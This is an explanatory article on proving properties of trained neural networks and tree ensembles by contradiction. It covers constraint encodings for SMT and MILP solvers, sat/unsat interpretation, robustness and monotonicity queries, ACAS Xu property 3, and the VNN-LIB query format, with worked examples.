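# Proving properties of machine learning models by contradiction: constraint encoding, solvers and testing

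## What does it mean to prove a property of a model by contradiction?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish what a program can and cannot do. Since about 2010, researchers have applied it to trained machine learning models, mostly neural networks but also tree ensembles, which add up the outputs of many decision trees. A common method is proof by contradiction. An engineer writes the model as a set of logical and arithmetic constraints, adds a constraint stating that a particular misbehaviour occurs, and passes them all to a solver, a program that looks for values satisfying every constraint at once. If no such values exist, no input in the range the engineer chose can produce the misbehaviour. If they do exist, the solver returns them, including an input that makes the model misbehave.

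### The model as a fixed function

During training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model, called weights, until the model's outputs fit a set of examples. Once training stops, the weights are fixed, and the model is a mathematical function f that always gives the same output for the same input. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, describes a network as a graph of small operations that turns one list of real numbers into another. The graph has no cycles, and even recurrent networks, which appear to loop, unroll into a chain whose length depends only on the length of the input.

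A network is easier to reason about than most software because it has no open-ended loops. Rice's theorem, a result in logic, shows that no tool can decide, for every program, whether it is correct. Urban and Miné (2021) conclude in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* that a tool for ordinary software must therefore give up full automation, handle only some programs, or leave some questions unsettled. If a network has no cycles and uses only piecewise-linear operations, a solver can in principle settle every question about it that linear constraints can express.

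What to prove is less obvious. In 1949 Alan Turing could prove that a small program computed factorials because the factorial already had a mathematical definition. Nobody has a comparable definition of "a picture of a cat", which is why people train networks to recognize one. Albarghouthi therefore focuses on particular properties one can expect of a network instead of trying to prove it correct outright. For example, changing each pixel of a photograph by at most 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, should not change the label. A model that estimates house prices should not lower its estimate when the floor area goes up.

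### From a property to a query

A property is an expectation about a model stated precisely enough to be true or false for every input. It has a precondition P, which picks out the inputs it covers, and a postcondition Q, which the output must then satisfy:

> for all inputs x, if P(x) then Q(f(x))

Computer scientists will recognise the shape from Hoare logic, a system for reasoning about programs that dates from 1969.

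The property makes a claim about every input in the range, usually infinitely many of them, so trying inputs one at a time can never finish the job. Its denial, however, concerns a single input. A statement "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, which means that the property fails exactly when some input meets the precondition and yields an output that breaks the postcondition. Such an input is a counterexample. With the name y for the output, a counterexample is a solution to three conditions taken together:

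- P(x)
- y = f(x)
- not Q(y)

The solutions to the three conditions are exactly the counterexamples, each paired with its output, so the property holds exactly when there are no solutions. The general principle in logic is that a formula is valid, meaning true under every assignment of values, if and only if its negation is unsatisfiable. The three conditions, written as constraints for a solver, make up the query. The same argument works if Q mentions the input as well as the output. It also works for the house-price example, which compares the outputs for two different inputs, but the query then contains two copies of the model, one for each input. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, defines the verification problem this way: find values that are consistent with the network and satisfy a given set of linear constraints on its inputs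 and outputs, or conclude that none exist.

The middle condition links the other two. A function gives exactly one output for each input, so once the solver chooses x, y is fixed. The first condition, the precondition, is worth checking, because if an engineer mistypes a range so that no input can meet it, the query has no solution whatever the model does, and the result proves nothing about the model.

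### A network small enough to check by hand

A network with three inputs shows all of this in miniature. The inputs i1, i2 and i3 each lie between 0 and 1. The network uses the activation function ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise:

- v1 = ReLU(i1 − i2)
- v2 = ReLU(2·i2 + i3)
- o = v2 − v1

Suppose someone expects the output o never to be negative. The precondition is that the inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the postcondition is o ≥ 0. The query consists of the input ranges, the three equations above and the negated postcondition, o < 0. It has a solution, so the expectation is false. At i1 = 1, i2 = 0, i3 = 0, the first unit gives v1 = ReLU(1) = 1, the second gives v2 = ReLU(0) = 0, and the output is 0 − 1 = −1.

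One counterexample is enough to refute the expectation, but it doesn't show how common the failure is. In this network, the output is negative whenever i1 is greater than 3·i2 + i3, which is true for one eighteenth of the cube of possible inputs. Refuting an expectation also doesn't prove its opposite. "The output is always negative" is false too, since the input (0, 1, 1) gives o = 3. Sometimes the opposite does hold. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023) works through a network of about the same size whose output never exceeds 0 for inputs in the given ranges. The paper refutes the expectation that the output is always above 0 with the input (−1, 2), which gives −3.5, but any other input in range would also have refuted it.

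A weaker expectation about the three-input network is that **o is at least −i1**. The only change to the query is that o < −i1 replaces o < 0. The old counterexample, (1, 0, 0), no longer works because o and −i1 are both −1 there. They are also equal at (0.5, 0, 0), where both are −0.5. The expectation holds everywhere in the cube, but testing any number of individual points cannot prove this.

### Sat, unsat and no answer

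A solver returns *sat*, for satisfiable, if some assignment of values meets all the constraints, and *unsat* if no assignment does. The query describes a failure, so sat means that the failure can happen and unsat means that the property is proved. Newcomers tend to reverse the two because "satisfiable" sounds like good news.

The third possibility is that the solver stops without an answer (*unknown*) or reaches its time limit (*timeout*). *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked one property on 45 networks for aircraft collision avoidance and got unsat for 41 and a timeout for the other four. A timeout is not evidence either way, so each of those four networks may have the property or lack it.

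A sat answer is also easier to confirm than an unsat one, because anyone can run the model on the input the solver returned and look at the output. An unsat answer comes with no input to try, so a reader has to either trust the solver or ask for a certificate, a record of the reasoning that a separate, simpler program can check.

A verifier is any tool that answers queries about models, whatever method it uses. It is *sound* if it never reports a false property as proved, and *complete* if it settles every query given enough time. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a tool that answered "unknown" to every query would be sound. Completeness can require far more computation. Katz and colleagues proved that answering even simple queries about ReLU networks is an NP-complete problem, and every known method for such problems can take exponential time in the worst case. Both terms usually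 apply to a model computed in exact real numbers, which differs slightly from the model a computer runs with rounded arithmetic.

Many verifiers give up completeness by replacing the model with a looser description that is easier to reason about. In the three-input network, for example, the input ranges imply that v1 lies between 0 and 1 and v2 between 0 and 3, so o lies between −1 and 3. This is a sound proof that o is at least −1, but it doesn't prove the expectation that o is at least −i1. The ranges alone allow i1 = 0, v1 = 1 and v2 = 0, which would give o = −1 and break the expectation. The real network cannot produce these values, because when i1 is 0 the first unit computes ReLU(−i2), which is always 0. Researchers call such a case a spurious counterexample. The looser description allows everything the real model can do and some things it cannot, so any property proved for it also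 holds for the real model, but a counterexample may be impossible in the real model.

### Where the method came from

The survey *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues, 2018) traces attempts to verify neural networks rigorously back to the early 2000s, mostly for avionics. The constraint-based approach began in 2010 with Pulina and Tacchella's *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*. Their network predicted the position of an industrial robot's hand along one axis from the angles of the robot's six joints. It had three hidden neurons and was trained on 141 examples, all with the hand within 0.35 metres of the centre. The property to prove was that the prediction would stay inside a given interval for every possible input.

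The neurons used the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped activation function that linear constraints cannot express exactly. Pulina and Tacchella covered the curve with a row of boxes and gave the solver the boxes instead. If the solver returned unsat, the real network was also safe. If it returned sat, they ran the real network on the input the solver had found and stopped if the violation was real. Otherwise, they made the boxes narrower and tried again.

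Pulina and Tacchella took this loop from software verification, where it is called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, or CEGAR. A CEGAR tool builds a simplified model of a program, looks for errors in it, and uses each false alarm to decide where the model needs more detail. Microsoft has used the technique to check Windows device drivers. Pulina and Tacchella called their version counterexample-*triggered* because a false alarm led to a finer approximation everywhere rather than in a particular place. The underlying method of turning a program and its specification into a formula for a solver is older, and descends from the work of Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare in the late 1960s.

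The network was good by the usual measure, with a typical error of 2.4 centimetres. Yet the solver found inputs that pushed the prediction beyond 0.55 metres, and the tightest interval that Pulina and Tacchella could prove safe was ±0.575 metres, about 64% wider than the one they wanted. For one easy query, making the boxes a hundred times narrower raised the solving time from 0.13 seconds to about 27 hours, so it made sense to start with wider boxes.

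*Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”* (2016), a commentary on the research blog decomposition.al, objects that anyone who needs an output to stay within a range can clip it to that range without proving anything. This is a fair objection for that property, but it doesn't apply to properties that relate the output to the input, because no fixed clipping range would enforce them. The commentary also questions what safety could mean for a network that sorts inputs into classes.

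For some years, the method was applied only to very small networks. A follow-up by Pulina and Tacchella reached 20 hidden neurons, and Ehlers mentions another group that found a network of 26 nodes challenging. In 2017, Ehlers published Planet, and Katz and colleagues published Reluplex. Both tools handled much larger networks, built with ReLUs. A ReLU consists of two straight pieces, so constraints can describe it exactly, and a solver that works through the cases won't return a spurious counterexample.

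The number of cases makes this difficult, since each ReLU may be on either piece and n of them allow up to 2ⁿ combinations. General-purpose SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers, which decide logical formulas containing arithmetic, performed poorly with so many cases. Planet pairs a solver for true-or-false formulas, which chooses a piece for each ReLU, with linear programming, which tests whether any input fits the choice. Reluplex extends the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programming, to handle ReLUs directly and split into cases only when it must. The aircraft networks that Katz and colleagues checked had 300 ReLUs each.

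## How is a trained model written as constraints?

To use the condition y = f(x) in a query, a solver needs f written as formulas. In these formulas, the model's weights are constants, and the unknowns are the inputs, the outputs and all intermediate values. An encoding is exact if its solutions are precisely the combinations of values that the model can produce in its own arithmetic. Exact encodings exist for ReLU networks, tree ensembles and networks that compute with small integers. For networks with sigmoid, softmax or attention, linear constraints give only an enclosure, a looser description that can produce spurious counterexamples.

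### ReLU networks

Each unit of a ReLU network adds up values from the previous layer, multiplied by fixed weights, adds a constant (the bias) and applies ReLU to the sum. The sum is already a linear equation. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) use the three-input network from the previous section as a running example in *PICID*, with all biases zero. If s1 and s2 stand for the two sums, the linear part of the network is:

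- s1 = i1 − i2
- s2 = 2·i2 + i3
- o = v2 − v1

What remains is v1 = ReLU(s1) and v2 = ReLU(s2). Neither is linear, but each consists of two linear cases, and an SMT solver accepts these as they stand:

- v1 = if s1 ≥ 0 then s1 else 0
- v2 = if s2 ≥ 0 then s2 else 0

Adding the input ranges and the negated postcondition completes the query. Convolution, average pooling and, once training has ended, batch normalisation are also weighted sums, so they need no new kind of constraint.

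MILP solvers have no "if". They accept linear inequalities and let some variables take only whole values, so the choice between the two cases has to become a number. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, use a variable a that is either 0 or 1, together with bounds l and u that the sum s can never cross. Four inequalities then replace v = ReLU(s):

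- v ≥ 0
- v ≥ s
- v ≤ u·a
- v ≤ s − l·(1 − a)

Suppose a is 1. The fourth inequality becomes v ≤ s, which together with the second gives v = s, and the first then requires s to be at least 0. This is the active case. The third inequality becomes v ≤ u, which is true anyway. If a is 0, the third inequality becomes v ≤ 0, so v = 0, and the second requires s to be at most 0. This is the inactive case, and the fourth inequality holds anyway because s is never below l. The inequalities allow no other combination of s and v, so the encoding is exact. Optimisation researchers call it "big-M", and according to *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) it is still the most widely used formulation for ReLU networks. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, proves that, given valid bounds, the if-then-else form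 and the MILP form of a whole network are either both satisfiable or both unsatisfiable.

In the small network the inputs lie between 0 and 1, so s1 lies between −1 and 1. With l = −1 and u = 1, the constraints for v1 are:

- v1 ≥ 0
- v1 ≥ i1 − i2
- v1 ≤ a
- v1 ≤ i1 − i2 + 1 − a

The other sum, s2, lies between 0 and 3. Because it is never negative, its ReLU is always active, and we can replace it with the equation v2 = 2·i2 + i3. The full query therefore has one 0/1 variable and two cases instead of four. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) points out that only "unstable" ReLUs, whose bounds lie on both sides of zero, need such a variable.

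The encoding is correct only if the bounds are true. Suppose an engineer enters u = 0.5 for s1 by mistake. The constraints then force v1 to be at most 0.5, and since v2 is never negative, o can't fall below −0.5. A solver would report o ≥ −0.5 as proved, although the real network returns −1 at (1, 0, 0). The wrong bound removes every input with i1 − i2 above 0.5 from the query without any warning.

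Bounds that are true but loose, such as l = −100 and u = 100 here, keep the encoding exact but make it slower to solve. Tjeng and colleagues measured the slowdown on a classifier of handwritten digits, for queries about small changes to an image. When they computed the bounds for all possible images instead of the small region in the query, the mean solving time per image rose from 0.08 to 56 seconds.

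Max pooling, which outputs the largest of several values, is encoded much like ReLU. Each candidate value gets a 0/1 variable, and exactly one of these variables equals 1. The output must equal the candidate whose variable is 1 and be no smaller than any other candidate. The encoder can leave out a candidate whose upper bound is below another's lower bound, because it can never be the largest.

### Tree ensembles

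A decision tree compares one feature of the input with a threshold at each node, goes left or right, and ends at a leaf that holds a number. Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, translates a tree with a rule that applies itself to each branch in turn:

- encode(leaf) = the number at the leaf
- encode(node) = if feature < threshold then encode(left branch) else encode(right branch)

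The ensemble's score is a constant base score plus the sum of encode(root) over all trees. This encoding is exact because the model divides the input space into a finite set of boxes and its output is constant on each box.

Kumar's models predict whether the ground will slide sideways in an earthquake, and a positive score means that it will. A simplified version has two trees and a base score of zero. The features are d, the depth of the groundwater in metres, p, the strength of the shaking, and r, the distance in kilometres to the nearest free face, such as a river bank:

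- h1 = if d < 2.5 then (if p < 0.42 then 0.3 else 0.5) else (if p < 0.42 then −0.1 else 0.05)
- h2 = if r < 1.0 then 0.2 else −0.3

The model should never predict sliding where the groundwater is deeper than 5 metres, so the query is d > 5 and h1 + h2 > 0. At that depth h1 can only be −0.1 or 0.05. Adding each of the two values of h2 gives four possible scores: 0.1, −0.4, 0.25 and −0.25. Two are positive, so the query is satisfiable. Kumar's counterexample is d = 5.5, p = 0.45 and r = 0.5, which scores 0.25. The full model had 100 trees and 2,380 leaves, all in one expression.

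*MLCHECK* (Sharma, Demir and colleagues, 2021) encodes a tree differently, giving every node a true-or-false variable that is true exactly when the parent's variable is true and the input meets the condition on the branch between them. Kumar also encodes explainable boosting machines, which add up scores from one lookup table per feature and from tables for some pairs of features. Each single-feature table becomes a chain of if-then-else terms. Merging neighbouring entries with equal scores cut those chains from 4,043 entries to about 2,900, but the six pairwise tables still needed about 23,400.

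A tree encoding can be wrong without any visible sign if it omits the base score. XGBoost, the library Kumar used, stores this score separately from the trees, so a program that reads only the trees gets every score wrong by the same amount. If the base score in the example were −0.3, the highest score at depth would be −0.05 and the expectation would hold, but the incomplete encoding would still give a false counterexample. The omission can also produce a false proof. If the base score were 0.1 and the property said that scores at depth never exceed 0.3, the incomplete encoding would have a maximum of 0.25, while the real model would have a maximum of 0.35.

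The encoding must also match XGBoost's rounding. XGBoost works with 32-bit numbers, and the closest one to 0.42 is about 0.419999987. XGBoost rounds both a site's shaking of 0.42 and the threshold of 0.42 to this value, so the shaking is not less than the threshold and the site goes right. If an encoder rounds the input but leaves the threshold at exactly 0.42, the same site goes left, and with deep groundwater h1 is −0.1 instead of 0.05. Kumar rounds both inputs and thresholds to 32 bits before passing them to the solver.

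### Binarised and quantised networks

Engineers often store a network's numbers in fewer bits to save memory and power on phones and other small devices. In a binarised network, the extreme case, nearly all weights and activations are +1 or −1. Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2017) showed in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* that such a network can be written as a formula that uses only true-or-false variables and no arithmetic. They describe this as the first exact Boolean representation of a deep neural network.

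A unit in these networks computes a weighted sum, adds a bias, rescales the result by batch normalisation and outputs the sign. One of their examples has two inputs, weights +1 and −1, and a bias of −0.5. After the sum y = x1 − x2 − 0.5, batch normalisation computes 0.12·(y + 0.1)/2 + 0.1, and the unit outputs +1 if this is at least zero. The translation takes four steps:

1. Solve for the weighted sum. The output is +1 exactly when x1 − x2 ≥ −1.27 (to two decimals).
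2. Round the threshold. The left side is always a whole number, so x1 − x2 ≥ −1 means the same thing. All the real-valued constants have now gone, with no loss of accuracy.
3. Replace each input with a Boolean variable, so that b1 is true when x1 is +1 and false when it is −1. A weight of −1 turns into a "not". The condition becomes "at least one of b1 and not-b2 is true".
4. Write the count as clauses, which are lists of variables or their negations joined by "or". Here a single clause, "b1 or not-b2", expresses the condition, and the output variable must be true exactly when it holds.

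The unit therefore outputs −1 only when x1 = −1 and x2 = +1. Larger units need a condition such as "at least 60 of these 100 are true", which can be met in too many ways to list. Narodytska and colleagues instead add helper variables that keep a running count, each standing for "at least j of the first i are true". Even so, the formulas for their digit classifiers, whose layers had 100 or 200 neurons, averaged about 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses.

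Quantised networks are more common in practice. They store each number as a small integer, often 8 bits long, whose last few bits represent a fraction. With two fractional bits, the integer 3 means 0.75 and 5 means 1.25. *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, 2019) encodes these networks as formulas over bit-vectors, which are fixed-length strings of bits with the same operations as a processor. Each unit becomes a sum of integer products, a right shift that drops the surplus fractional bits, the addition of the bias, and two if-then-else terms that keep the result between zero and a maximum. In the example, multiplying 0.75 by 1.25 gives the integer product 15, which the shift turns into 3, or 0.75, instead of the exact answer, 0.9375. The constraints reproduce this rounding error because they perform the same shift.

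A property proved for a network that computes with real numbers may not hold for the quantised version. Giacobbe and colleagues compared the two versions of a digit classifier on 244 images. For a quarter of the images, the real-number network was robust to small changes and the 6-bit network was not.

The bit-vectors must also be long enough. A product of two B-bit numbers can need 2B bits, and adding up k products needs about log₂ k more. With fewer bits, a large sum in the formula can wrap round to a negative number that the device would never compute. The direction of rounding matters too. Giacobbe and colleagues define the operation as rounding towards zero but encode it as an arithmetic shift, which rounds down. For −15 and two fractional bits, the shift gives −4 and rounding towards zero gives −3. Whoever writes the encoding needs to find out which way the device rounds.

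Encodings with the same solutions can differ greatly in how hard they are to solve. Giacobbe and colleagues first wrote each long sum as a chain, adding one term at a time, and the solver ran past its 16-hour limit on every query for networks of more than 6 bits. When they instead split each sum repeatedly into halves, the solver finished every query for networks of up to 10 bits. In *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2021) computed a range for every value and deleted the if-then-else branches that those ranges ruled out. Their tool settled 318 queries with this step and 88 without it. They also proved that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard if properties may use bitwise logic, which suggests that it is harder than the NP-complete problem of verifying ReLU networks.

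### Sigmoid, softmax and attention

Any finite set of linear constraints, even with if-then-else, describes a shape with flat sides. A sigmoid is curved everywhere, so no such set can match it exactly. The difficulty goes beyond linear constraints. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) considers whether any algorithm can settle every query about networks with sigmoid and similar functions. It shows that this question is equivalent to one about the exponential function that Alfred Tarski raised in the 1950s and that was still open at the time.

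Verifiers can instead enclose the curve. For instance, between s = 0 and s = 2, the sigmoid lies between the lines 0.5 + 0.19·s and 0.535 + 0.197·s. These lines are never more than 0.05 apart on that interval, and verifiers can use them in a query in place of the function. Pulina and Tacchella's boxes also enclosed the curve.

Attention, the operation at the heart of the transformers behind today's language models, is harder to enclose. For each word, an attention layer computes a score against every other word, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average. The scores are sums of products q·k in which *both* factors depend on the input, whereas an ordinary layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, start from an existing method that bounds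 each product with two planes. If q lies between qL and qU, and k between kL and kU, then:

- q·k ≤ kU·q + qL·k − qL·kU
- q·k ≥ kL·q + qL·k − qL·kL

The first inequality comes from multiplying out (q − qL)·(kU − k), which can't be negative, and the second from doing the same with (q − qL)·(k − kL). For factors between 0 and 1, the upper plane is q. At q = 0.9 and k = 0.1, it allows a product of up to 0.9, although the true value is 0.09. A second upper plane, which touches the surface on the other side, reduces to k and allows only 0.1. Neither upper plane is tighter everywhere, and carrying both through every layer makes the number of planes grow exponentially. Liu and colleagues therefore express the smaller of the two with a ReLU (the smaller of A and B is A − ReLU(A − B)) and apply existing ReLU bounds.

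Softmax, the step that turns scores into weights, divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials, so every weight depends on every score. Most methods enclose the weights first, then the weighted average. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) directly finds the exact minimum of the average when each score can vary independently within its own range. Raising one score while the others stay fixed moves the average in only one direction, so the minimum lies where every score is at an end of its range. The result still encloses the transformer's behaviour rather than matching it exactly, because the real scores all depend on the same input and can't vary independently.

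With any enclosure, *unsat* is still a proof, but *sat* may be a false alarm. Verifiers use enclosures even for ReLU networks, which have exact constraints, because enclosures are quicker to solve. If the variable a in the MILP form may take any value from 0 to 1, the four inequalities describe a triangle around the bent line of the ReLU. Gokavarapu proves that this triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the line for the given bounds. For the small network, the triangle's upper edge is v1 ≤ (i1 − i2 + 1)/2. When all three inputs are 0, this permits v1 = 0.5 and hence o = −0.5, which violates the expectation that o is at least −i1. The real network returns 0 for these inputs, so the counterexample is spurious. The verifier must then tighten the enclosure or return to the exact constraints.

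### Checking an encoding against its model

The easiest check is to run the real model on each counterexample. Kumar did this for every one and found that the scores agreed. Sharma and colleagues depend on this check because their solver works on an imitation of the model under test. They train a decision tree or a small network to imitate the model, encode the imitation, and discard any counterexample that isn't also a counterexample for the original. Their constraint for the predicted class allows two classes with equal scores to both satisfy it, and running the original catches any false alarm this causes. However, the imitation doesn't enclose the original, which may do things the imitation never does, so an unsat answer about the imitation proves nothing about the original.

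Re-running counterexamples can't detect an encoding that wrongly excludes failures, because an unsat answer comes with no input to run. It would miss the mistaken bound u = 0.5. A better test is to fix the inputs in the constraints at particular values, leave out the property, and solve for the output. A correct exact encoding of a network or ensemble allows exactly one output, which matches the model's. With the mistaken bound, fixing the inputs at (1, 0, 0) leaves no solution, which reveals the error. Kumar compared the encoded boosting machine with the original on 20 test samples, and they agreed to within 10⁻¹².

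Twenty samples would very likely expose a missing base score, because it changes every output. They could easily miss a badly rounded threshold, which matters only for inputs almost exactly at the threshold. It therefore makes sense to include inputs at each threshold and just on either side of it. For networks, the equivalent is inputs that push the sums close to their bounds.

A proof on paper, such as the case-by-case argument for the four MILP inequalities, shows that the encoding is correct but not that a program implements it correctly. Certificates don't show this either, because they start from the constraints. Isac and colleagues note that the proofs PICID produces don't cover the step that turns the network and the property into equations.

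## How is an expectation written as a constraint?

A query keeps the precondition of an expectation and negates its postcondition. Negating linear constraints is mechanical: "at most" becomes "more than", "A and B" becomes "not A or not B", and "A or B" becomes "not A and not B".

### Thresholds and local robustness

The simplest properties limit a single output, such as Kumar's rule that the score must not be positive where the groundwater is deep:

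- Property: for all x, if d > 5 then f(x) ≤ 0
- Query: d > 5 and f(x) > 0

The precondition can combine several features. Kumar also expects no sliding at sites more than 2.5 kilometres from a free face with shaking below 0.35 g. The query for this expectation is r > 2.5, p < 0.35 and f(x) > 0.

The property that researchers study most, according to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), is local robustness. Suppose a network assigns a photograph x₀ to class c. Every image within a distance ε of x₀ should then get class c too. If "distance" means the largest change to any one pixel, the precondition is just a lower and an upper bound for each pixel. Class c wins when it outscores every other class:

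- Property: for all x within ε of x₀, y_c > y_j for every other class j
- Query: x is within ε of x₀, and y_j ≥ y_c for at least one other class j

With ten classes, the postcondition joins nine comparisons with "and", so the negation joins their negations with "or". If a solver doesn't accept "or", the user can write nine queries, one for each rival class, and the network is robust if all nine are unsat. If the negation uses "and" by mistake, the solver looks for an image on which all nine rivals score at least as high as c, and unsat means only that c always beats at least one of them.

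### Properties that compare two outputs

Local robustness also compares two outputs, but one is known in advance. Running the network on x₀ gives c, which goes into the query as a constant. In monotonicity, individual fairness and equivalence, both outputs are unknown. For example, a score of 0.3 for one building site can't show that a model is non-monotone without another site's score to compare it with. A counterexample is therefore a pair of outputs, and the query needs a set of model constraints for each.

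Kumar's monotonicity property is that stronger shaking never lowers the score:

- Property: for all x and x′ that differ only in shaking, if p ≤ p′ then f(x) ≤ f(x′)
- Query: x and x′ differ only in shaking, p ≤ p′ and f(x) > f(x′)

Individual fairness is the idea that a model should treat similar people similarly. In a strict version for a lending model, two applicants who differ only in a protected attribute, such as sex, must get the same decision. If a positive score means approval:

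- Property: for all x and x′ that differ only in the protected attribute, f(x) > 0 exactly when f(x′) > 0
- Query: x and x′ differ only in the protected attribute, f(x) > 0 and f(x′) ≤ 0

One query covers discrimination in either direction, because the solver can assign either applicant to x. A looser version could also let the two incomes differ by a small amount.

Equivalence concerns two models, f and g, that receive the same input. An engineer might want it after compressing a network to fit on a phone:

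- Property: for all x, f(x) and g(x) differ by at most ε
- Query: f(x) − g(x) > ε or g(x) − f(x) > ε

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) also describes a version that compares the predicted classes instead of the scores.

A second copy doubles the number of ReLUs, which squares the number of combinations in the worst case, from 2ⁿ to 2²ⁿ. In the three-input network, raising i1 never raises o, because it can only raise v1, which o subtracts. A solver checking this with two copies has four cases to consider instead of two, because each copy has one ReLU that could be on either piece. The precondition is also usually wide, because monotonicity has to hold across the whole input range. This makes the bounds on each sum loose, so fewer ReLUs can be fixed to one piece in advance.

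Katz and colleagues faced both difficulties with global robustness, which requires that any two inputs within δ of each other receive scores within ε of each other. They could prove it only for small networks. Kumar's two-copy query for a monotone ensemble of 100 trees took 480 seconds, while single-copy queries typically took under 5. Kumar also found that monotonicity can be proved by checking each tree separately, because a sum of non-decreasing functions is also non-decreasing. This took 0.6 seconds for all 100 trees. The separate checks can't refute monotonicity, because other trees may make up for one that decreases.

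### A sentence translated in full: ACAS Xu property 3

Katz and colleagues checked 45 networks built to replace the large lookup table in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes five measurements of the aircraft and an intruder, and scores five possible pieces of advice: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. Property 3 is that "clear of conflict" will not have the lowest score if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft.

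Katz and colleagues turned the first half of the sentence into ranges. The networks work with rescaled inputs, so the ranges need rescaling too. Intruder speed, for example, runs from 0 to 1,200 feet per second. Subtracting 600 and dividing by 1,200 turns 960 into 0.3. The tutorial CAISAR's *Functional properties of ACAS-Xu* lists the rescaled bounds, rounded here:

| Input | Original range | Rescaled range |
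|---|---|---|
| x0, distance to intruder | 1,500 to 1,800 feet | −0.3035 to −0.2986 |
| x1, direction of intruder | −0.06 to 0.06 radians | −0.0095 to 0.0095 |
| x2, intruder's relative heading | 3.10 to π radians | 0.4934 to 0.5 |
| x3, own speed | 980 to 1,200 feet per second | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| x4, intruder's speed | 960 to 1,200 feet per second | 0.3 to 0.5 |

In the formal property, "directly ahead" means within about 3.4 degrees to either side, and "moving towards" means a heading within 2.4 degrees of exactly opposite. The property also limits distance and speed, which the sentence doesn't mention. It excludes three of the 45 networks, which handle cases where the previous advice was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will stay vertically separated for at least a minute. Headings run from −π to π radians, so −3.12 is as close to head-on as 3.12, but the precondition includes only the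 positive value. A proof of property 3 therefore doesn't cover an intruder whose course is slightly off head-on in the other direction.

The second half of the sentence is the postcondition. If y0 is the score for "clear of conflict", some other score must be lower:

- Postcondition: y0 > y1 or y0 > y2 or y0 > y3 or y0 > y4
- Negation: y0 ≤ y1 and y0 ≤ y2 and y0 ≤ y3 and y0 ≤ y4

The query consists of the ten input bounds, the network and the four inequalities in the last line. Negating robustness produced an "or", but negating this property turns its "or" into "and", so a single query is enough.

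A constraint that compares scores must specify whether a tie satisfies it. CAISAR's tutorial explains the postcondition with ≥, but its code uses >. If "clear of conflict" ties for the lowest score, the postcondition holds with ≥ but fails with >. The strict version is safer, because the advice given after a tie depends on how the surrounding software breaks it.

### VNN-LIB, the standard format

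Most neural network verifiers read queries in a format called VNN-LIB. The model sits in a separate file, usually in ONNX, a common format for trained networks. In VNN-LIB 1.0, names beginning with X stand for inputs and names beginning with Y for outputs, and the operator comes first. After the input bounds, a file for property 3 ends like this:

```
(assert (<= Y0 Y1))
(assert (<= Y0 Y2))
(assert (<= Y0 Y3))
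(assert (<= Y0 Y4))
```

These lines describe the failure. The annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, treats every such file as defining a counterexample, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Whoever writes the file must negate the property by hand, which Cordeiro and colleagues list among the format's weaknesses.

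This is easy to get backwards. *ACAS Xu Collision Avoidance*, a tutorial for the verifier NNV, states property 3 correctly but describes the output constraints in a VNN-LIB file as "the safety property" and explains y1 <= y2 as "the score for advisory 1 must not exceed advisory 2". Read that way, the file above would require the advice that property 3 forbids.

An author who forgets to negate the expectation asks the solver for an input on which the network behaves well. Usually there is one, so the solver returns sat and the tool reports a violation. Running the network on that input reveals the mistake. But if the network misbehaves on every input in the range, the query is unsat and the tool reports the property as proved. Papers also differ in what Q stands for. In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022), Q is the undesired behaviour, so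 the queries contain Q rather than "not Q".

VNN-LIB 1.0 had no formal grammar, and different verifiers came to accept incompatible variants. It also allowed only one network, with one input and one output, so people merged both copies into a single model file when a query compared two copies of a network. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that the merged file is not the one that runs in practice, and that merging stops solvers from sharing bounds between the copies.

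Daggitt (2025) announced the new version in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* that December. It allows several networks in one query, several inputs and outputs per network, and constraints on values inside a network. Without the input ranges and the version line, the query for "raising i1 never raises o" could look like this:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input A real [3])
  (declare-output B real [1]))
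(declare-network f_copy
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input C real [3])
  (declare-output D real [1]))
(assert (<= A[0] C[0]))
(assert (== A[1] C[1]))
(assert (== A[2] C[2]))
(assert (> D[0] B[0]))
```

The "equal-to" line marks both networks as the same model, so a solver can reuse results about one for the other. An "isomorphic-to" line is for networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. The word "real" lets the solver treat the model as if it computed in exact real numbers. The author writes "float32" instead if the result must hold for 32-bit arithmetic.

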